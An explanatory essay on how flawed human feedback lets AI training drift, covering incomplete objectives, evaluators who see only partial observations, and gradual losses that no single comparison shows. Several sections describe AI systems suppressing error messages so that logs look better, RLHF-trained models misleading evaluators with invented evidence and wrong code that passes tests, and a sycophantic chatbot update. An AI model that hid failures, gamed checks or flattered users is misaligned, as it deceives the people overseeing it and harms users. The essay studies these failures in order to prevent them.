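| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 73% |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 73% |

True quality rises until the agent divides its time equally, then falls, while the evaluator judges every step to be an improvement. The slope of true quality is

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{u}} - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{10-u}}$$

which is positive below $u = 5$, negative above it, and falls without limit as the hours on security run out. The last hour taken from security costs 0.84, more than three times what the first three hours gained.

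Early checks can be misleading. True quality rises with every win between $u = 2$ and $u = 5$, so a developer who audited the evaluator in that period would find it trustworthy. The comparisons don't change when $u$ passes 5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and true utility increases with each of them. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives an AI system an objective that increases with some of the attributes but omits at least one. The system then changes the world step by step until the objective is as high as possible.

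Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could take a little more from an omitted attribute, give it to an included one, and raise the objective further. In the website example, the hours spent on security fall to zero.

The main theorem concerns how bad the result can get. Pick any level of true utility $c$, however low, and call a state acceptable if it is feasible and has a utility of at least $c$. Suppose that for every $c$ the set of acceptable states is compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Then optimising any incomplete objective eventually brings true utility down to $c$ or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof has three steps:

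1. Because the set is compact, it contains a state where the objective is at least as high as in any other acceptable state.
2. From that state, take a little from the omitted attribute and give it to an included one. The resource constraint allows this as long as the omitted attribute has room to fall.
3. The objective is now higher than in any acceptable state, so a system that keeps raising it must leave the acceptable set.

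In the website example, the hours on security can't fall below zero, so true quality never drops below 3.16. The theorem's full effect appears if true quality is $-e^{-u} - e^{-v}$ and $v$ can go below zero, as it might if the agent saved time by introducing vulnerabilities. With the same budget, quality is −0.14 at $u = 2$, −0.01 at $u = 5$, −1 at $u = 10$ and −148 at $u = 15$.

Compactness fails if true quality is $u + v$, because the agent can then move any amount from $v$ to $u$ and quality stays at 10. The theorem therefore needs trade-offs that get worse as the agent moves more from one attribute to another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it is enough for the value gained per extra unit of resources spent on each attribute to shrink toward zero as the attribute grows, provided that value and resource use add up across attributes and the resources needed to increase an attribute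 by one unit never approach zero. Diminishing returns are common, so the theorem probably covers many real cases, although few systems push an objective all the way to its limit.

One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, those two end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. In a simulation, true utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell. It eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective included.

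Designers often have good reasons for leaving attributes out of an objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives with employment and business contracts, which omit things because covering everything would be too costly or because nobody could enforce the terms. Economists study related situations as the principal–agent problem, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes as designing incentives for an agent whose actions are only partly observable.

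Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is to forbid the agent from changing the omitted attributes. If the agent has used only seven of its ten hours, with $u = 2$ and $v = 5$, it can raise $u$ to 5 and improve true quality from 3.65 to 4.47. But if it starts at $u = 2$ and $v = 8$, all ten hours are already in use and it can't improve anything.

The other remedy is to update the objective regularly so that it contains whatever is currently most valuable per unit of resources. At $u = 2$ and $v = 8$, an extra hour is worth about 0.35 on appearance and 0.18 on security, so the person would reward appearance until the two values became equal at $u = 5$, then stop. Updating works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. If the system might be wasteful, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

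Both remedies assume that someone can see $v$. In this model, the person observes the whole state of the world, but the objective leaves part of it out. An evaluator who can't see security can't know to stop at $u = 5$.

Showing $v$ to some of the evaluators helps less than one might expect. Suppose a share $f$ of them judge by $\sqrt{u} + \sqrt{v}$ and the rest judge by $\sqrt{u}$, that all are equally sensitive, and that training uses the pooled verdicts on small changes. The pushes on $u$ balance when

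$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{u}} = \frac{f}{2\sqrt{v}}, \quad\text{so}\quad v = f^2u$$

If half the evaluators check security, training settles at $u = 8$, where true quality is 4.24, the same as at the start. If only a tenth do, true quality settles at 3.46. A developer would do better to train only on verdicts from the evaluators who check security, if there are enough of them to overcome the noise.

### When the policy affects what the evaluator sees

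The robot hand changed what the evaluators saw by moving between the camera and the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation mathematically.

Let $s$ be everything that happens in one episode, such as an attempt to install some software, and let $G(s)$ be its true value. The evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file. Several different episodes could produce the same log, and the evaluator believes that each possible episode $s'$ is the real one with probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$. Judged quality is the average true value under this belief:

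$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

The evaluator's choices between episodes follow the Bradley–Terry model, with $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the judged quality of each episode. With unlimited comparisons, standard training learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. It therefore favours the policy with the highest average judged quality, $J_{\text{obs}}$, but the developer wants the one with the highest average true quality, $J$.

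This description is generous to the evaluator, who has exactly the right values and is wrong only about the facts. A real evaluator doesn't know precisely which policy produced the log. If it did, and reasoned perfectly about that policy, its overestimates and underestimates would cancel out and the two averages would be equal.

Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of an episode as $G_{\text{obs}} - G$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is $G - G_{\text{obs}}$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. Write $E^+$ and $E^-$ for a policy's averages of these errors. A policy $\pi$ can then go wrong in two ways relative to another policy $\pi^*$:

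- **Deceptive inflation:** $\pi$ has a higher $E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** $\pi$ has a lower $E^-$ and a lower $J$. It corrects an unfairly low opinion but loses true quality along the way.

The researchers illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The advisor is better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

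Their main theorem on these failures takes $\pi^*$ to be a truly best policy and $\pi$ to be a policy that standard training favours. It assumes that each episode always produces the same observation, that $\pi$ isn't truly best, and that $\pi^*$ isn't among the policies that look best. Then $\pi$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the definitions, which give $E^+ - E^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$ for every policy. Since $\pi$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but is worse,

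$$\big(J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big) + \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big) > 0$$

Rearranging the terms and replacing each $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ with $E^+ - E^-$ gives

$$\big(E^+(\pi) - E^+(\pi^*)\big) + \big(E^-(\pi^*) - E^-(\pi)\big) > 0$$

At least one bracket must be positive. If it is the first, the policy shows deceptive inflation, and if it is the second, overjustification.

The theorem classifies failures but doesn't show how often they happen. The word "deceptive" refers only to the effect on the evaluator's beliefs, so a policy can meet the definition without intending to deceive. A policy can also look better than it is and still be the best one available, so overestimation isn't always a sign of failure.

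### The installation log

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second package that needs it. The evaluator sees only the log. The driver alone is worth 1, and both packages together are worth 11. If the second installation fails, the total is −4 when the log records the error and −5 when the assistant suppresses it.

If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have hidden a failure. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure. The table shows the average true value and the average judged value of each option in two settings:

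| Assistant's choice | True, 50% success and 50% suspicion | Judged | True, 10% success and 90% suspicion | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try, recording errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, suppressing errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the assistant should try the installation and record any errors, but suppressing them looks better to the evaluator, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation. Recording errors would look best only if the evaluator's suspicion exceeded 83%. In simulated training, the assistant switched between the two behaviours where the theory predicted.

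Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't solve the problem in the second setting, where the installation will probably fail and the assistant should stop. A suspicious evaluator takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore favours overjustification, in which the assistant attempts the installation anyway and shows the full error messages, because they prove that it isn't hiding anything.

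Making the evaluator less suspicious doesn't help either. A suppressed failure leaves the same log as stopping, and a success looks far better, so suppressing errors looks better on average than stopping if there is any chance of success. When that chance is below one third, stopping is the right choice, but training won't teach the model to stop, however suspicious the evaluator is.

Sometimes no change in the evaluator's answers can fix the problem. Lang and colleagues describe two actions whose normal outcomes look identical, though one action is better. The better action occasionally leads instead to a third outcome that looks different. If the evaluator favours the shared appearance, training picks the worse action, because it produces that appearance every time. If the evaluator favours the third outcome, training picks an action that leads directly to it.

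Suppressing error messages is also interference, which *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines as an action that gives a person a less informative observation than another available action would.

### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

If developers knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, they could look for a value function that explains the comparisons in the light of those beliefs. Lang and colleagues work out how much this would reveal. With unlimited comparisons, a candidate $\tilde G$ predicts the same win rates as the true $G$ if and only if

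$$\tilde G = G + G' + c$$

where $c$ is the constant that comparisons never determine. The extra function $G'$ has to meet two conditions. Its average under the evaluator's belief must be zero for every possible observation, and it must be a sum of rewards for the individual states in an episode, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such functions the ambiguity. It vanishes when the only one is zero everywhere, and the comparisons then determine $G$ up to a constant.

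The ambiguity remains in the graphics driver example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the comparisons determine only their average value, 11. A value of 11 for each case fits the data, but so does 21 with messages off and 1 with messages on. A policy trained on the second pair of values would switch off error messages, even though the developer had described the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

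In another example, an assistant installs Python and may then install the NumPy package. By default, the log shows nothing if NumPy installs successfully, so the evaluator can't tell whether the installation succeeded or the assistant skipped it. The assistant can also produce a detailed log, but the evaluator would rather not read it. Here the ambiguity does disappear. Because each state has its own reward, the value of skipping the installation can be worked out from other episodes that the evaluator can identify. The value of a silent success can then be worked out from the average value of skipping and silent success.

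Lang and colleagues tested both methods with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. The chance of a successful installation was 50% except in the second row, where it was 10%. In the NumPy rows, trust is the probability that the evaluator gives to a silent success:

| Setting | Standard training | Training that models beliefs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, 50% suspicion | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Record errors |
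| Driver, 90% suspicion | Record errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 90% trust | Skip the step | Install silently | Install silently |
| NumPy, 10% trust | Install with a detailed log | Install silently | Install silently |

Standard training failed every time, but modelling the beliefs gave the best choice in three of the four settings. The remaining ambiguity explains its failure in the first row. The same ambiguity was present in the second row, so the researchers attributed that success to luck. Only the two NumPy results are good evidence for the method, and they come from a problem with few possible episodes.

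Developers would never know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. If the comparisons leave no ambiguity about the evaluator's values, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the learned values. If some ambiguity remains, correcting for the evaluator's beliefs can backfire. In one example, some of the value functions that fit the comparisons lead to worse policies than standard training does.

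People also don't form beliefs about every detail of an episode. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a vulnerability. The true value of the code is the sum of its features' strengths, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about that feature. The evaluator's feedback uses the same weights but applies them to the strengths the evaluator believes are present.

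In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator judges four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. The evaluator believes that none of the four has a vulnerability, so the feedback contains no information about how much vulnerabilities matter. A learning algorithm could fit the feedback perfectly while assigning a positive reward to vulnerabilities. Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. The feedback now determines the value of every feature, even though the evaluator still misses the first vulnerability.

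The evaluator has to notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes, so that their beliefs across all the examples vary enough to separate the features. This is a much weaker requirement than noticing every flaw, but the developer also has to know which flaws the evaluator missed.

For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from inside a large AI model. One version of the model would read everything that happened. A second version would imitate the evaluator's limited understanding, perhaps because it was prompted to think like a typical evaluator or taken from an earlier stage of training. Developers would use the second version's features to learn what the evaluator values, then apply those values to the first version's features. Lang and Forré haven't tested this, and they describe the imitation step as the most speculative part, since a model can give the answers a person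 would give while still representing facts that the person missed.

### What scores would change

Switching to scores wouldn't help an evaluator who can't see $v$. If the website evaluator marked the pages' appearance out of 100, the marks would rise as the agent moved time from security to appearance. Random drift in $v$ would also continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would still apply, because it covers any objective that increases with $u$, whether it comes from scores or comparisons. In the installation example, an evaluator asked for a score would give $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is already higher when the agent suppresses errors. Lang and Forré's main theory assumes that the evaluator can give exact scores, but the feedback still doesn't reveal the value of a vulnerability that nobody notices.

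Comparisons do lose a little more than scores when developers try to correct for beliefs, because of the missing constant. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child named Alice scores four stories that differ in four features:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
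| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The scores determine the value of each feature: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors would reveal only the differences between the scores. Feature values of 1, 5, 4 and −7 produce the same differences, because they shift every story's score by the same 3 points. Under these values, Alice appears to like rule-breaking, although she dislikes it. A fifth story with only a moral lesson would distinguish the two sets of values, so in this case comparisons need one more story than scores do.

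Comparing outputs can also reveal omissions that scoring a single output would miss, because the second output may contain something the first lacks, such as the warning about bleeding in the warfarin example. Once every answer from the policy leaves out the warning, comparing them with each other won't reveal the omission, but comparing them with a stored answer that contains the warning still could.

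## Losses too small to notice in one comparison

An evaluator can also miss damage to a property they can easily see, if the damage happens gradually. Suppose a patient on warfarin asks a chatbot about ibuprofen. The first version answers "Do not take it", the next two answer "You shouldn't take it" and "It's best not to take it", and a later one answers "You may want to avoid it." A pharmacist who compares each version with the one before may find the two warnings equally firm every time, but would see at once that the last is weaker than the first.

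### Why small differences add up

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change a person can reliably detect. Psychologists often set it at the gap where people pick the larger of two items 75% of the time.

Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) brought this idea into the theory of preference. Luce imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and a row of 401 cups that goes from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so has no preference between them, but prefers the first cup to the last. Economists had usually assumed that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C.

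Luce replaced that assumption with the semiorder, in which every item has a value and a person prefers one item to another only if the gap between their values is large enough. If the threshold is 1 and A, B and C have values of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

A fixed threshold still limits which items can tie. If A beats B and B beats C, then A is at least twice the threshold above C, so no fourth item can tie with both A and C. If a researcher finds such an item, a single fixed threshold can't explain the person's choices.

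### Ten approved steps

Suppose an evaluator notices only differences of 1 unit or more in a chatbot's fluency or caution. Starting from version 0, each new version gains 1 unit of fluency and loses 0.4 units of caution. The evaluator and the developer agree that a unit of caution is worth four units of fluency, so each version is worse than the last by the equivalent of $4 \times 0.4 - 1 = 0.6$ units of fluency.

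| Version | Fluency gained since version 0 | Caution lost since version 0 | Change in true quality | Verdict against the previous version | Verdict against version 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Better | Better |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | Better | Better |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Better | Worse |
| 5 | 5 | 2.0 | −3.0 | Better | Worse |
| 10 | 10 | 4.0 | −6.0 | Better | Worse |

When the evaluator compares each version with the previous one, they always see a gain in fluency and no loss of caution, so they approve all ten steps. If they compare each version with version 0 instead, they notice the loss at version 3. They then weigh the loss of 1.2 units of caution, worth 4.8, against the gain of 3 units of fluency, and reject the new version.

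With a fixed reference, the evaluator would notice the same loss but rightly accept it if a unit of caution were worth only one unit of fluency. The unnoticed loss, however, would stay below 1 unit no matter how long training lasted, whereas with a moving reference it can be almost 1 unit per step. Updating the reference less often helps only if the interval is long enough. In this example, the evaluator would catch the loss if the developer replaced the reference every three versions, but not every two, because the loss over two steps is only 0.8 units.

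The evaluator in this example is taking a shortcut. *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) traces it to work by Amos Tversky and Ariel Rubinstein. A person choosing between two options first checks whether one is better in every respect. If neither is, the person ignores any respect in which the two are similar and decides based on the rest. This saves effort because the evaluator never has to work out how much fluency would make up for a slightly weaker warning.

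Tversky built sequences of options in which each differed slightly from the next in the most important respect and clearly in another. People who ignored the slight difference preferred each option to the next, but preferred the last option to the first. When Tversky told them about this inconsistency, they typically thought they had made a mistake somewhere.

### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) presents the best-known philosophical version of this problem. A person wears a device that delivers a constant electric current, with settings from 0 (painless) to 1,000 (excruciating). Once a week, she may turn the dial up by one setting in return for $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She has tried the settings beforehand and can't feel any difference between neighbouring ones, so taking the money seems reasonable every week. At setting 1,000 she has $10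 million, and would gladly give it all back to return to zero.

Quinn's answer was that she should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. As Asgeirsson explains in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, she then has to keep to the plan even if changing it would better serve her preferences. This is the problem with the answer, because when she reaches the stopping point, one more turn still seems to bring her money without harm. A developer could likewise decide in advance to accept only five new versions, but without a way to measure the loss, five would be a guess.

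Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argue that the self-torturer also has a longer-term aim, to live a relatively pain-free life. No single turn of the dial prevents this, and she can judge whether she has achieved it only over the whole period. On their view, this aim permits her to stop somewhere within a vague range of settings, even though one more turn, considered alone, would look better.

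They also describe a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets every earlier step, thinks an accident caused the pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. This person seems rational in accepting each time, even though the result is just as bad. An evaluator who sees only the current version and the previous one is in a similar position. Telling the evaluator to be more careful would achieve little, since each verdict is reasonable given what the evaluator can see. The developer knows that the comparisons form a series, so the developer has to arrange a comparison between versions further apart in it.

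In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson replies that the puzzle is a version of the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Most philosophers conclude that the claim about single grains must fail somewhere, even if nobody can say where. Elson argues that, similarly, some turn of the dial must do more harm than good.

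In Elson's model, each turn adds 5 units of benefit from money and multiplies the total harm from pain by about 1.33. The tenth turn is worth taking because it adds only about 4.4 units of harm, but the eleventh adds about 5.8. By the sixteenth, she would be better off if she had never started. Real preferences are vaguer, so she can only aim to stop near the point where benefit most exceeds harm.

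The chatbot example has no such peak, because every step makes the same bad trade, so the developer should refuse the first step. Unlike the self-torturer, who can't turn the dial back, a developer who has saved version 0 can return to it.

Elson sets aside whether the person really can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. If she can't, it is hard to see what would justify refusing the money.

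### Differences that appear in other comparisons

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, think Quinn's argument goes wrong at this point. As Tenenbaum and Raffman describe their reply, they let the self-torturer try the settings many times in different orders and describe the pain each time. She might call the pain moderate 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% of the time at the next, and slight otherwise. Her descriptions of settings 0 and 1,000 are completely different, so the frequencies must change between at least some neighbouring settings. She should treat such a change as evidence of more pain, and at some point the extra money will no longer make up for the extra pain.

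Collecting this kind of evidence takes a lot of work, because she would have to describe each of the two settings about 33,000 times for the gap between 3.7% and 4% to reach two standard errors.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that she may care only about how she feels now, not about the words she would use on other occasions. This objection is weak when applied to an AI developer, who cares about what happens to patients and uses the evaluator's impressions only as evidence.

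Voorhoeve and Binmore show how a third option can reveal a difference that a direct comparison hides. Suppose a person switches back and forth between settings 750 and 751, and at both she reports "great pain" half the time and "very great pain" half the time. She would never find a difference this way. But when each setting comes straight after setting 0, she reports "very great pain" 49% of the time at 750 and 51% at 751. With about 5,000 reports at each setting, this gap would reach two standard errors.

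Comparing both versions with a third can also expose a difference too small for the evaluator with a threshold of 1 to notice directly. When judged on caution alone, versions 0 and 1 tie because they differ by only 0.4 units. But version 0 beats version 3 by 1.2 units, while version 1 ties with version 3 because it is only 0.8 units ahead. Version 0 must therefore be more cautious than version 1. The third version has to be the right distance away, since version 10 would lose to both and so would not help distinguish them.

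To find the best setting, Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest comparing every setting with the same baseline. The self-torturer asks how much money she would need at setting 0 to be as well off as at setting 11 with the $110,000 she would have earned by then. Her answer might be $60,000. For setting 749, she might be willing to pay $50,000 to stay at 0. She takes the settings in an order that keeps similar ones apart, so that she can't fall back on the shortcut. For settings close to 0, she needs a more distant baseline. Each setting gets a single number, so the ranking can't go in a circle. This procedure requires more from her than comparisons do, because she has to name amounts of money.

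### When repetition reveals a small loss

Thurstone's model suggests that repeated comparisons can also reveal small differences. In the model, each look at an item produces a slightly different impression. There is no threshold below which a difference has no effect, so the better item wins slightly more than half the time even when the gap is very small, and enough comparisons will show which item is better.

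Suppose people prefer the better of two versions 51% of the time. In Thurstone's simplest case, this gap is about one twenty-seventh of the gap that produces a 75% preference. With $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of the observed share is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For a lead of one percentage point to equal two standard errors,

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.01}\right)^2 = 10{,}000$$

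Even with 10,000 comparisons, the observed share would fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance. Reaching that level 80% of the time would take about 19,600 comparisons.

Detecting a loss takes far fewer comparisons when the versions are further apart. If each step produces a gap this small, versions ten steps apart produce a preference of about 60%, and about 100 comparisons are enough to place that two standard errors from 50%. A developer with a fixed number of comparisons should therefore use most of them on distant versions instead of checking every step thoroughly.

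The steps in the chatbot example are larger. Suppose a unit of caution is one just-noticeable difference, measured by the 75% rule, and people judge only caution. They would then pick the older of two neighbouring versions 61% of the time, and about 90 comparisons would be enough to detect the loss at each step. They would pick version 0 over version 10 more than 99% of the time.

The harm in this example comes from evaluators who treat a small loss as no loss. If the evaluator also counted small losses when weighing fluency against caution, the older version would win most of the overall comparisons too, because each new version is worse. A moving reference would then do no harm, provided the developer collected enough verdicts.

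More comparisons don't help if the evaluator has a hard threshold. An evaluator who chooses at random whenever the gap in caution is below 1 unit would still pick each of two neighbouring versions half the time. The developer would have to compare versions that are further apart. To find out whether evaluators have such a threshold, developers could make a small, known change to an answer and collect several thousand verdicts on it. They would need to randomise the order and use many evaluators, since position bias or one person's repeated mistakes could otherwise look like a slight preference.

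Voorhoeve and Binmore point out that limited precision doesn't have to create a hard threshold. A meter that displays only whole kilovolts misses most small increases, but if the voltage keeps rising, the display must eventually change. Suppose an evaluator scored caution the same way, rounding down to a whole number. If caution fell from 10 to 6 in ten equal steps, the score would drop at four of them. Even a coarse score could therefore reveal a loss that comparisons with the previous version would miss, as long as the evaluator's standard stayed the same.

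### Near-ties in preference data

For many preference datasets, people had to choose a winner even when two answers seemed equally good. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from an Anthropic dataset. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The dataset lists the first as the winner, but the average gap in reward between the two was only 0.0027 across ten reward models trained on the data.

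Liu and colleagues recommend offering a tie as a third answer and using an extended Bradley–Terry model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. With rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a person picks the first answer is

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2 - \delta)}}$$

The formula for the second answer is the same with the rewards swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". The constant $\delta$ acts as a minimum perceivable difference, because an answer needs a lead of $\delta$ to win half the time. Unlike with a hard threshold, people still notice smaller differences some of the time. If $\delta$ is 1.1, two equally good answers tie in 50% of comparisons. With a lead of 1.1, the better answer wins 50% of comparisons, ties 40% and loses 10%.

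Now suppose people have to choose, and toss a coin whenever they would have called a tie. The better answer then wins 70% of the time, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry model converts to a gap of 0.85 instead of 1.1. Liu and colleagues prove that forced choices always shrink the measured gap but never reverse it. With $\delta$ at 1.1, very small gaps shrink by about a quarter, while large ones shrink by at most 0.51.

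Making evaluators guess when two outputs seem equal also adds noise. If they would call a tie in half their comparisons of a close pair, letting them record ties halves the number of comparisons needed to detect a small difference.

The damage is worse if people don't break ties at random. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is more fluent, and everyone who would have called a tie picks the fluent one. It then wins 75% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.1 where there is none. But people who feel unsure may still lean slightly toward the better answer. Forcing them to choose would then provide information that an "about equal" button would discard. The 51% preference in the earlier calculation could be such a leaning.

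Liu and colleagues found that training with ties produced better language models than training without them. But few datasets contain ties from people, so language models labelled the ties, and the experiment doesn't show how human evaluators would use a tie option. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) also studies scaled comparisons as an alternative to a plain choice between two for people teaching robots.

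A tie option wouldn't have prevented the chatbot's loss of caution if the evaluator had judged each pair as a whole, because every new version was visibly more fluent. The developer would have had to ask about caution separately. An evaluator with a hard threshold would then have answered "about equal" all ten times. In Rao and Kupper's model, a tie is most likely when the gap is zero, so the best fit to those ten answers gives all eleven versions the same caution. The fit would be wrong by 4 units, an error the developer could detect by asking the evaluator to compare version 10 with version 0.

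## Measured cases of drift, and attempts to prevent it

The chatbot that slowly stops warning its users is an invented example, but researchers have measured similar problems in real language models. In some cases, evaluators approved more of a model's answers even though the answers were no more accurate, and in others a model lost a quality that nobody was checking. Some of these models were not trained on comparisons, so their cases show a weakness of feedback in general.

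### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning to further train a small Llama model that answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They then asked 35 people to judge answers from before and after this training. Each person could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right.

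In a second task, a coding model wrote Python programs. Ten students had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run their own tests. The researchers had better measures of correctness for both tasks. People without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and the researchers checked each program with an average of 34 tests.

Only one of the experiment's three training signals was comparative. It came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users see two models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one.

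| Training signal | Comparative? | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: reward model trained on Arena votes | Yes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading: reward model trained on judgements of single answers | No | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming: the two simplest tests | No | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

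Wen and colleagues report that approval rose by 9.4 points with the comparative signal, while correctness fell by 1.8. That fall is fewer than five answers in 250, so it is safer to say only that correctness didn't improve. The evaluators' error rate rose about twice as much with the other two signals, which gives no reason to blame comparisons in particular. Because the evaluators judged one output at a time, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have picked the old or the new answer if they had seen both side by side.

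After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented evidence that people found more convincing. The coding model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed the students' tests. In one case, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect signal, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

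### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a serious problem with the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The policy received only the opening of each story, less than a tenth of the average story's length. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question.

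A policy in this position can't learn to answer correctly, and a reward model without access to the story can't reward correct answers, so training could improve little except how persuasive the argument sounded. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the original code, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the comparative setting with a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering, and both the policy and the reward model could now read the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to chance (50%). When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance.

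A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team argued that many companies also shorten texts during training, and that it had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Evaluators who lack that time are a real problem, but a developer who wanted correct answers would normally let the policy read the text it was answering questions about.

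The original figures therefore show what can happen when correctness is almost completely invisible during training, but they are weak evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. The corrected run is mildly encouraging for comparisons, since a reward model trained on people's preferences greatly improved accuracy once it had the relevant information. However, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study.

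*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar gap between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of its model's responses received a perfect rating of 5. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. Satisfaction was measured with a score, so misleading language can also please evaluators who grade single answers.

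### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These are absolute judgements, because users rate one answer without comparing it to another. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't explain how it produced the main signal, so the episode is poor evidence against training on comparisons.

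Before release, OpenAI tried the new version with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the model. It reports only the overall result, that users seemed to like the update. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

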